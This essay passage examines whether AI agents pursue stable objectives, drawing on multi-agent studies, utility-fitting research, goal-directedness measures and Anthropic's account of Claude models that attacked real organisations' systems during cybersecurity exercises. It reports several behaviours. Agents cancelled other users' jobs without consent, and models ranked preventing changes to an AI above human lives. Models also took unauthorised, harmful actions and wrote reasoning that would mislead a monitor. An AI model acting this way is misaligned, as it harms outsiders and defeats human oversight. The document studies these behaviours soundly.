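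The comparison is less exact for enforcement. Human workers already dislike fines and disapproval, while a machine avoids them only if its objective gives it a reason to. But a court can fine the company that runs the robot, which gives the company a reason to keep the robot from breaking vases. Both kinds of enforcement depend on the quality of the institution, and *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) proposes aligning institutions and AI systems together.

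### Teams that do worse than one agent

The same gaps appear when AI agents give each other instructions. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* argues that developers focus too much on individual models and so underestimate what groups of them can do. Suppose a manager tells an agent to reduce an office's costs. The agent asks a second one to cut the cleaning bill, and the second asks a third to find a reason to end the cleaners' contract. Each agent only chooses a means to the goal in its instructions, but together they have adopted the goal of ending the contract, which no person set. As the chain gets longer, the original instruction constrains the last agent's actions less.

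The paper borrows a remedy from contract theory, *residual control rights*, which determine who decides when the instructions don't cover a case. People would still make irreversible decisions and value judgements, and agents would handle urgent or routine decisions. The paper offers no way to detect when many small, routine decisions add up to a large risk, and it doesn't claim that a systems theory would solve today's problems immediately.

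Two studies from late 2026 measured what can go wrong in such groups. *Aligning AI Teams* (Srinivasan, Matthews et al., 2026) compared one AI agent with a team of nine, a manager and eight programmers, all running on the same model. The study repeated the comparison with five Claude models, usually with about 30 runs per arrangement. In one task, the agents built a program to decide which hospital patients to treat for sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Their instructions were to catch at least 95% of cases and keep the average cost at or below $1,000 per patient. No program could do both, because 28 of the 100 test patients had sepsis and catching 95% of them meant treating at least 27. Treating 27 patients at $4,000 each and discharging the rest at $500 each costs an average of $1,445.

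The teams gave cost more weight than single agents did. With the model Mythos Preview, the team caught a share of sepsis cases 59 percentage points lower than the single agent did. The gap was about 35 points for Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, but only 1 for Sonnet 4.6 and 5 for Opus 4.1. In a second task, building a news recommender that avoided misinformation, Mythos Preview had the smallest gap, at 3 points, while the others ranged from 12 to 17. A developer therefore couldn't have predicted a team's behaviour from tests of a single agent, or from the same team's results on another task.

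Srinivasan and colleagues attribute much of the sepsis result to *diffusion of responsibility*. Agents in teams were less likely to test the complete program, notice that it would harm patients and try to fix it. Averaged over the models, the share of cases caught was 24 percentage points higher for single agents than for teams, but the difference shrank to 4 points once the researchers accounted for those three behaviours. The explanation fits the news task less well. Group chats and peer review didn't reliably help. The best remedy was to have the manager write a safety document and put one programmer in charge of safety, with authority to change anyone's work. In the sepsis task, this raised the share of cases caught by an average of 32 points over the ordinary team.

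Unlike those agents, which shared a task, the agents in *Worse Together* (Paliskara, Namchittai and Lampinen, 2026) each served a different person, and the people's requests competed for a shared resource. The study used 77 scenarios in four settings and up to five models. It compared these teams with a *coordinator*, a single agent that served everyone. The table shows the results for two models in three of the settings, as percentages of the best possible outcome. The team agents could exchange messages.

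| Setting | Opus 5 coordinator | Opus 5 team | Sonnet 5 coordinator | Sonnet 5 team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Researchers sharing a computing budget | 64 | 30 | 32 | 12 |
| Programmers sharing a release deadline | 92 | 81 | 93 | 78 |
| Patients sharing a clinic's calendar | 84 | 71 | 74 | 65 |

In the fourth setting, where personal assistants arranged group meals and trips, the coordinator fulfilled a particular user's request about twice as often as the teams did.

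The coordinator had an advantage because it saw every request in one place. But missing information doesn't explain all of the teams' failures. In clinic scenarios where the facts about a patient arrived over several calls, teams of Opus 5 agents failed some urgent patients even though an agent often had everything it needed to book them. Larger teams also did less. In the computing-budget setting, the share of Sonnet 5 agents that ever acted fell from 66% in teams of four to 10% in teams of sixteen.

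GPT and Qwen agents cancelled or shrank other users' computing jobs without consent between 3.9 and 7.1 times per run, while Opus 5 agents never did. The group usually scored higher in runs with such interference, so an objective that counted only the total value of completed work would encourage it.

A rule built into the ordering platform helped with the group orders. The agent that placed an order had usually been sent the relevant request but often ordered before reading it. Paliskara and colleagues reran failed Opus 5 episodes, this time blocking checkout until the agent had read all its messages. The request survived in 73% of these reruns, compared with 46% of reruns with no changes. Giving one agent sole control of checkout barely helped. These results support the idea that rules outside the agents can fill gaps in their instructions, though someone has to control the platform to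 impose them.

A group can also fail in a way that averaging its members' behaviour would not reveal. *Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (2026) tested groups of nine agents choosing between services with limited capacity. In two models, groups used the services markedly better when members received different random numbers than when they all received the same one. The agents chose each service at nearly the same overall rate in both cases, but they tended to make the same choice when given the same number and spread out when given different ones.

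### What can anyone test?

A defender of the agent-environment model can point out that these experiments depend on it. The task had a stated goal and a score for how many sepsis cases the program caught, which let Srinivasan and colleagues show that teams were less safe. They drew the boundary around one agent, then around nine, and measured each time. An agent with a defined boundary and a stated objective can fail a test, but it is hard to say what result would count against the advice to consider the wider system.

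Some of the social criticism can be tested. For example, a researcher could measure how often judges follow a risk score, and whether they treat the two groups differently when they override it. In such cases, Selbst and colleagues are asking for a larger boundary, which the model can accommodate if someone collects the data.

Dobbe and colleagues instead propose obligations for the people who build and run a system. An auditor can check whether bus passengers had a way to object, whether anyone answered and whether an objection ever changed a route. No score shows that the final route was right, and a city could hold a consultation and ignore it. But a test against the stated objective can't reveal that the objective is wrong. The bus program could pass every test of its passengers' total travel time, and the city would still have to ask the people on the estate why they had stopped taking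 the bus.

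## Do today's AI systems behave as the model says?

The can-collecting robot has one objective, and its designer can point to the line of code that computes it. Language models such as Claude and ChatGPT are trained with several objective functions, but none of these is computed when the models are in ordinary use. It therefore takes experiments to find out whether such a system acts as if it were maximising something.

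### How developers make a language-model agent

Training starts with prediction. The model receives a passage as a series of *tokens*, which are words or pieces of words, and gives a probability to every possible next token. Its loss on each one is

loss = −log p(the token that came next)

With natural logarithms, the loss is 1.39 if the model gave the right token a probability of 0.25, and 0.69 if the probability was 0.5. The training program repeatedly adjusts the weights to reduce the average loss. The average loss is an objective function, but there is hardly an environment, because the model's guess has no effect on the passage.

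Developers then train the model on examples of good answers and on feedback. In a common method, people compare pairs of answers, and a second network learns to give each answer a score r such that

P(people prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^−(r_A − r_B))

If answer A scores 1.1 points higher than the other answer, there is a 75% chance that people prefer A. Reinforcement learning adjusts the language model to produce high-scoring answers, usually with a penalty for differing greatly from its earlier version. Each answer is a whole episode, as in Jiang's contextual bandit.

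Some developers also write down principles. In Constitutional AI, Anthropic's 2022 method, a model criticises and rewrites its answers according to a list of principles, and a model's judgements replace some of the human comparisons. The principles are ordinary prose, so they affect the objective only through a judge that turns them into scores.

Training on tasks with checkable results looks most like the textbook. The language model writes out its reasoning, runs commands and reads the output, and it receives a reward if, for example, its program passes the tests.

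After release, a language model's weights usually stay fixed. A supervising program, like the one in the coding assistant, samples tokens from the language model's probabilities. The goal is a sentence in the prompt.

| Stage | Objective function | Does the output affect what the model receives next? |
|---|---|---|
| Predicting text | Low prediction error | No |
| Feedback on answers | High score from a learned judge | Usually not |
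| Tasks with checkable results | Reward for success | Yes |
| Ordinary use with tools | None | Yes |

Early training therefore has the objective that the agent-environment model requires but no environment that responds, while a released agent has such an environment but no objective. *The Hot Mess of AI* (Hägele, Gema and colleagues, 2026) describes language models before reinforcement learning as dynamical systems, not optimisers. Developers have to train them to act like optimisers, and this training may only partly work.

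### Simulators and characters

*Simulators*, a 2022 essay by the pseudonymous writer Janus, instead compares a model trained to predict text to the laws of physics, which produce hurricanes without having any goal. Such a model can continue a general's speech or a swindler's letter. Those characters have goals, but the model that simulates them need not have any.

Murray Shanahan, Kyle McDonell and Laria Reynolds developed a similar idea in *Role Play with Large Language Models* (2023). They imagine a chatbot that plays twenty questions and claims to have thought of an object. If the user asks for the final answer several times from the same point in the conversation, the chatbot may name a different object each time, all consistent with its earlier replies, because it never settled on one. Shanahan and colleagues think the model similarly maintains, at any moment, a range of characters that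 fit the conversation. They add that a user can still lose real money to a chatbot that is only playing a swindler.

This description is a better fit for a model trained only to predict text than for one also trained with rewards on thousands of tasks. *The Persona Selection Model* (2026), by Sam Marks, Jack Lindsey and Chris Olah, tries to describe both. In their account, predicting text teaches a model to play many characters, and later training selects and refines one of them, the Assistant. This would help explain why Jose and Stastny's models misbehaved less widely when their instructions described reward hacking as acceptable, since cheating suggests a dishonest character only when it goes against instructions.

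A simulator still has a policy, since it maps a history to probabilities. But the role-play account gives reason to doubt that it has a single stable objective. If the account is right, changing the setting should change the objective the system appears to pursue.

### The argument from exploitation

Some AI safety researchers have argued that a sufficiently capable system must have a stable objective, however its developers trained it. Shah describes and criticises this argument in *Coherence arguments do not imply goal-directed behavior*. The argument is that anyone who departs from expected utility theory must be following a *dominated strategy*, which means that some other strategy never does worse and sometimes does better.

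The flat-hunting program that preferred B to A, C to B and A to C is an example. Suppose it owns flat A and will pay £10 to exchange any flat for one it prefers. A dealer sells it B, then C, then A again, leaving it with its original flat and £30 less. After 100 rounds it has lost £3,000. Philosophers call this a *money pump*. Similar arguments exist for von Neumann and Morgenstern's other consistency conditions. A system that nobody can exploit would have to meet all the conditions, and their theorem would then apply to it.

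Shah's objection, that any behaviour maximises some utility function, also applies to the example of the flats. The £30 is a loss only if the program values nothing but flats and money. If it also values moving house, the £30 bought it three moves. The argument therefore needs an assumption about what the system values, which isn't part of the theorem.

*Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* accepts this reasoning as technically sound but contends that it misses an important connection between consistency and goals. The connection might be the one Katja Grace describes in her reply for AI Impacts, that consistency creates a pressure towards goal-directed behaviour. Someone who builds a flat-hunting program will notice the missing £3,000 and fix the program, because they do care about flats and money.

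The philosopher Elliott Thornley made a different objection in *There Are No Coherence Theorems* (2023). He argued that the theorems don't show that an agent which breaks their conditions must follow a dominated strategy.

Thornley's main example concerns completeness, the condition that an agent can compare any two options. Suppose an agent can't rank a week in Rome against a week of hiking, and a £50 surcharge on Rome doesn't change that. It might swap Rome for hiking, then swap hiking for Rome with the surcharge, and end up £50 worse off. But it can avoid this by never choosing anything worse than an option it has already turned down. After giving up Rome at the normal price, it refuses Rome with the surcharge, so its preferences can stay incomplete.

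John Wentworth and David Lorell replied the same year that such an agent would often have a reason to fill the gaps in its preferences. Suppose a program manages a park and can't compare wildlife with visitors' enjoyment. One plan adds 3 units of wildlife but removes 1 unit of enjoyment, and another does the reverse. Neither plan improves both, so the program rejects them. If it expects to receive the two offers equally often, though, accepting both would add an average of 1 unit of wildlife and 1 unit of enjoyment per offer. A program that accepts both acts as if it had an exchange rate between wildlife and enjoyment.

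This answer works where such bargains are available, but it may leave other gaps in an agent's preferences. The dispute matters for safety because Thornley has proposed using such a gap deliberately, by training agents to have no preference between being shut down sooner and later. That design would be unstable if every capable system had to have complete preferences.

### Do models have consistent preferences?

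In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) tested whether the choices of real models fit a utility function. They wrote 500 short descriptions of outcomes, such as receiving a pet parrot or AIs gaining the right to own property. They then asked 23 models which of two outcomes they preferred, swapping the order to cancel any bias towards the first option.

They gave each outcome x an average utility μ(x) and a variance σ²(x), chosen to fit the answers as well as possible:

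P(x preferred to y) = Φ( [μ(x) − μ(y)] / √[σ²(x) + σ²(y)] )

Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the averages differ by 1 and each variance is 0.5, the model should choose x about 84% of the time.

The formula fitted larger models' preferences better. The largest models' preferences formed a circle, like the one with the flats, in fewer than 1% of the sampled sets of three outcomes. Choosing by coin toss would produce a circle in a quarter of them. Their preferences over gambles also came closer to expected utility. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

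The utilities fitted to GPT-4o's choices implied that it would trade about ten American lives for one Japanese life, and that it valued its own wellbeing above that of a middle-class American. Larger models gave lower utility to futures in which their values had changed, though Mazeika and colleagues note that this isn't evidence that the models actively resist such changes.

One result fits the textbook less well. The usual return multiplies rewards by the same γ for every step of delay, but GPT-4o's choices about money followed a hyperbolic curve, on which a sum n months away is worth roughly 1/(1 + kn) of its face value. If k is 0.1, the agent takes $1,000 now over $1,150 in two months, which is worth about $958 to it. But it prefers $1,150 in 26 months to $1,000 in 24, since these are worth about $319 and $294. If it kept using the same curve, its preference would reverse as the dates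 approached, which never happens with a constant γ.

Trhlik, O'Flynn and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs Contain Multitudes*, repeated the experiment with 50 outcomes and five models, but placed each choice inside a task, such as writing a news article, a Reddit post, a school essay or a video script. The broad order of the outcomes hardly changed, with an average rank correlation of 0.96 between settings. But 60.8% of outcomes changed rank significantly between at least two settings. For the median pair of outcomes, the largest exchange rate was 2.47 times the smallest.

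Some of these changes affect conclusions about safety. In the school essay setting, Claude Sonnet 4.6 ranked preventing changes to an AI above preventing one death in six of seven world regions. It did so for two regions in the video script setting and for none in the other settings. A safety tester who used only one of these settings could draw the wrong conclusion about the rest. The plain question in the original study is also a setting, and it was among the more unusual ones.

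This is roughly what the role-play account predicts, but it isn't decisive, because people also write different things in a school essay and on Reddit. Trhlik and colleagues didn't try to separate a change in the model's preferences from a change in its prediction of what the user expects. Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) raised a similar doubt in *Randomness, Not Representation* about surveys of models' cultural values. Researchers who run these surveys often assume that the results reflect the model and not the survey's design.

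### Do the preferences motivate anything?

In the agent-environment model, a utility function is supposed to guide action, but an AI system that answers a questionnaire consistently might not act on those answers. Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested this with seven AI models. They fitted each model's utilities, which predicted 94.4% of held-out choices. They then asked the model to write essays, grant abstracts, incident reports and translations for a competition in which a sponsor would fund an outcome if the work won. The model had ranked that outcome high in one version of the task and low in the other. Panels of other models judged which piece was better without seeing the prize.

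| Comparison | Share of decided contests won | Clear improvement, out of 28 model–task pairs |
|---|---|---|
| High-ranked prize against low-ranked prize | 51.2% | 0 |
| Instruction to make an effort against no such instruction | 76.8% | 25 |
| "World-class" writer against "skilled" writer | 61.2% | 10 |

A plain request for effort improved the models' work, so they had room to do better, but offering a prize they had ranked highly didn't improve it. They may have treated the sponsor's offer as fiction, but the offer did affect their work when the prize was a harmful cause. That work won only 40.5% of contests against work written with no prize on offer. Training against harmful requests could produce that result even if the models weren't weighing outcomes.

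These results count against treating the fitted utilities as the model's objective, but something stable may still guide its choices. *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?* (2026) inferred models' preferences from their decisions when outcomes were uncertain, and found that the inferred preferences predicted later actions considerably better than the preferences the models stated.

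### Wrong goals or a hot mess?

Russell's argument concerns machines that pursue the wrong objective competently. Hägele and colleagues asked whether models' mistakes look like that. They divided the error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance

Suppose the right answer is 10. A system that always answers 14 has a bias of 4, no variance and a squared error of 16. A system that answers 6 half the time and 14 the other half has no bias, a variance of 16 and the same average squared error. The first system seems to pursue the wrong target, while the second is inconsistent. Hägele and colleagues call the share of the error that comes from variance *error-incoherence*. It is 0 for the first system and 1 for the second.

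The researchers tested Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 family on science and general knowledge questions, programming tasks and questions about AI risk, usually with at least 30 attempts at each. Error-incoherence rose with the length of the reasoning or the number of actions. Longer reasoning usually means a harder question, so they also compared attempts at the same question. Attempts longer than the median were less consistent but about as accurate. The question itself may explain part of this difference, because a short argument may lead to only one or two of the available answers, while a long one can lead to any of them.

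Larger Qwen3 models made more consistent errors than smaller ones on easy questions and less consistent errors on the hardest, though the second trend was noisy. In a separate experiment, Hägele and colleagues trained small networks to imitate an optimiser step by step. As the networks grew, bias fell faster than variance, so they learned the right objective sooner than they learned to pursue it consistently.

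Hägele and colleagues conclude that failures of advanced AI on complex tasks may resemble industrial accidents more than the steady pursuit of a bad goal. *Anthropic's "Hot Mess" paper overstates its case* objects that error-incoherence is a ratio, so it can be high even when the error is tiny. A system with a variance of 0.001 and a bias of 0.000001 would count as almost completely incoherent, although it hardly ever goes wrong. It also argues that larger models were no less consistent than smaller ones in most of the experiments. One of the "Hot Mess" paper's authors replied that the measure concerns only whether errors agree across attempts, and accepted that some of the writing had overstated the implications for safety.

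The finding about length is more certain than the forecast. The measure also requires tasks with a known right answer, and the researchers believe none of their tasks had a seriously mistaken objective. They expect bias to dominate when training rewards the wrong thing, because a more capable model would pursue the wrong objective more accurately. Their results are therefore no reason to worry less about reward hacking.

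### How hard do models try?

A model can fail because it lacks an ability or because it doesn't use one. Everitt, Gârbacea and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating the Goal-Directedness of Large Language Models*, separate these with a ratio:

goal-directedness = (actual score − random score) / (score with full use of abilities − random score)

Researchers asked eight models to build towers from blocks between 5 and 10 centimetres high. In one task, the model had to stack the two tallest blocks, but its measurements were noisy, so it needed to measure each block several times. The researchers also tested how well the model could estimate heights when that was its only task, and used the result to calculate how tall a tower it should be able to build. If random towers average 15 centimetres, the model's towers average 16, and full use of its abilities would give 17, its goal-directedness is 0.5.

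Most of the models scored below 1. Every model took fewer measurements when measuring was part of a larger task. Gemini 1.5 Pro wrote that it should probably measure each block again, but did not. Telling a model to "really go for it" helped somewhat. These models date from early 2025 or before, and the researchers left out reasoning models because they often invented the results of their own actions, so the scores may be a poor guide to current agents. The scores also cover only the goal in the prompt. A model that stops measuring early could be following another aim from its training, such as keeping answers short.

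Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, also looked inside a model, GPT-OSS-20B, which they had navigate small grids to a goal square. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests the model was responding to the task and not to a familiar layout. The model always succeeded when it first had to fetch a key to open a door.

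When Arghal and colleagues removed the door and left the key, the model still collected the key in 17% of runs, and three quarters of its wasted moves were towards it. The model may have carried this habit over from other games, where keys are usually worth collecting. The researchers also trained simple programs on the model's internal activity, which could recover a rough map of the grid and some of the moves the model was about to make. Most of its actions fitted that map. This supports the agent-environment model better than behaviour alone, because it suggests that something like a belief about the state connects observations to actions. However, the evidence comes from one model in a very simple world.

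### When the simulation was real

The clearest case of AI systems mistaking their environment occurred outside the laboratory. In four incidents, Claude models in cybersecurity exercises gained unauthorised access to real organisations' systems. Their instructions stated that they had no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) disclosed three of these in July. At the time, the company described them as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to think the targets were part of the exercise.

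In September, Anthropic withdrew that explanation, writing that it had relied too heavily on what the models said they believed. The most serious incident involved Claude Mythos 5, which released harmful software to the public and repeatedly described its surroundings as simulated. Anthropic later showed separate copies of the model the same evidence, one piece at a time, and they judged 79% of it to come from real systems. During the incident, the model had clearly recognised such evidence in about 1% of its steps.

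An agent that tracks a hidden state by Bayes' rule should do better. Suppose it starts 99% sure that it is in a simulation and then sees ten independent signs, each twice as likely in the real world. The odds that it is in the real world rise from 1:99 to 1,024:99, a probability of about 91%. The agent could resist this conclusion by supposing that the simulation is good enough to produce all ten signs. Another Claude model did conclude that it was inside a replica of the entire internet. But such an elaborate simulation should have seemed unlikely from the start.

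The link between belief and action was weak too. Anthropic reran the Mythos 5 incident from a point just before a harmful decision and added evidence that the target was real. The share of replies acknowledging that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%, but the model went ahead about 45% of the time with or without the added evidence. In another test, the model put the chance that its target was real at 5%, then lowered its estimate to 1 or 2% when asked why it was continuing. If completing the exercise has a value of 1 and harming an outsider has a value of -100, an agent should stop once that chance passes about 1%.

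An objective that counts only the exercise, and so gives no weight to harm to outsiders, could explain some of what Anthropic found. It would make the evidence irrelevant, and it fits Russell's warning about omissions. But it doesn't explain why an unambiguous statement that the system was on the public internet always stopped the original plan. A reminder to stay within the task stopped the model 90% of the time when it came last in the conversation, but 40% of the time after the model had taken three more steps. A fixed objective doesn't explain why the same sentence became less effective so quickly. A policy defined over whole histories can represent this, as it can represent any behaviour, but it wouldn't have helped anyone predict it.

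Other parts of the agent-environment model fit the incidents. Each run involved about 10 to 34 hours of active work, and Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned exercise and no attempt to hide anything. An observer who knew the task could have predicted much of what the models would try next. Some models also responded to what they learned. The model that had believed it was attacking a replica stopped when it realised that the systems were real, although it usually continued when Anthropic reran that point. Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that the company was part of the exercise, and it attacked less often when Anthropic added signs that it had no permission.

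The role-play account could explain the misreading, since a character in a hacking exercise would expect everything to belong to the exercise. Anthropic couldn't identify a single cause in training. It also found that the model's written reasoning would have misled one of Anthropic's new monitoring systems, which judged from that reasoning that no real harm was occurring.

Anthropic then built a simulated version of the incident to test other models. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while the newer Claude Opus 5 and Claude Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. The two newer models took such actions only after stating that their surroundings were simulated. This time the statement was true, so the test can't show what they would do on real systems.
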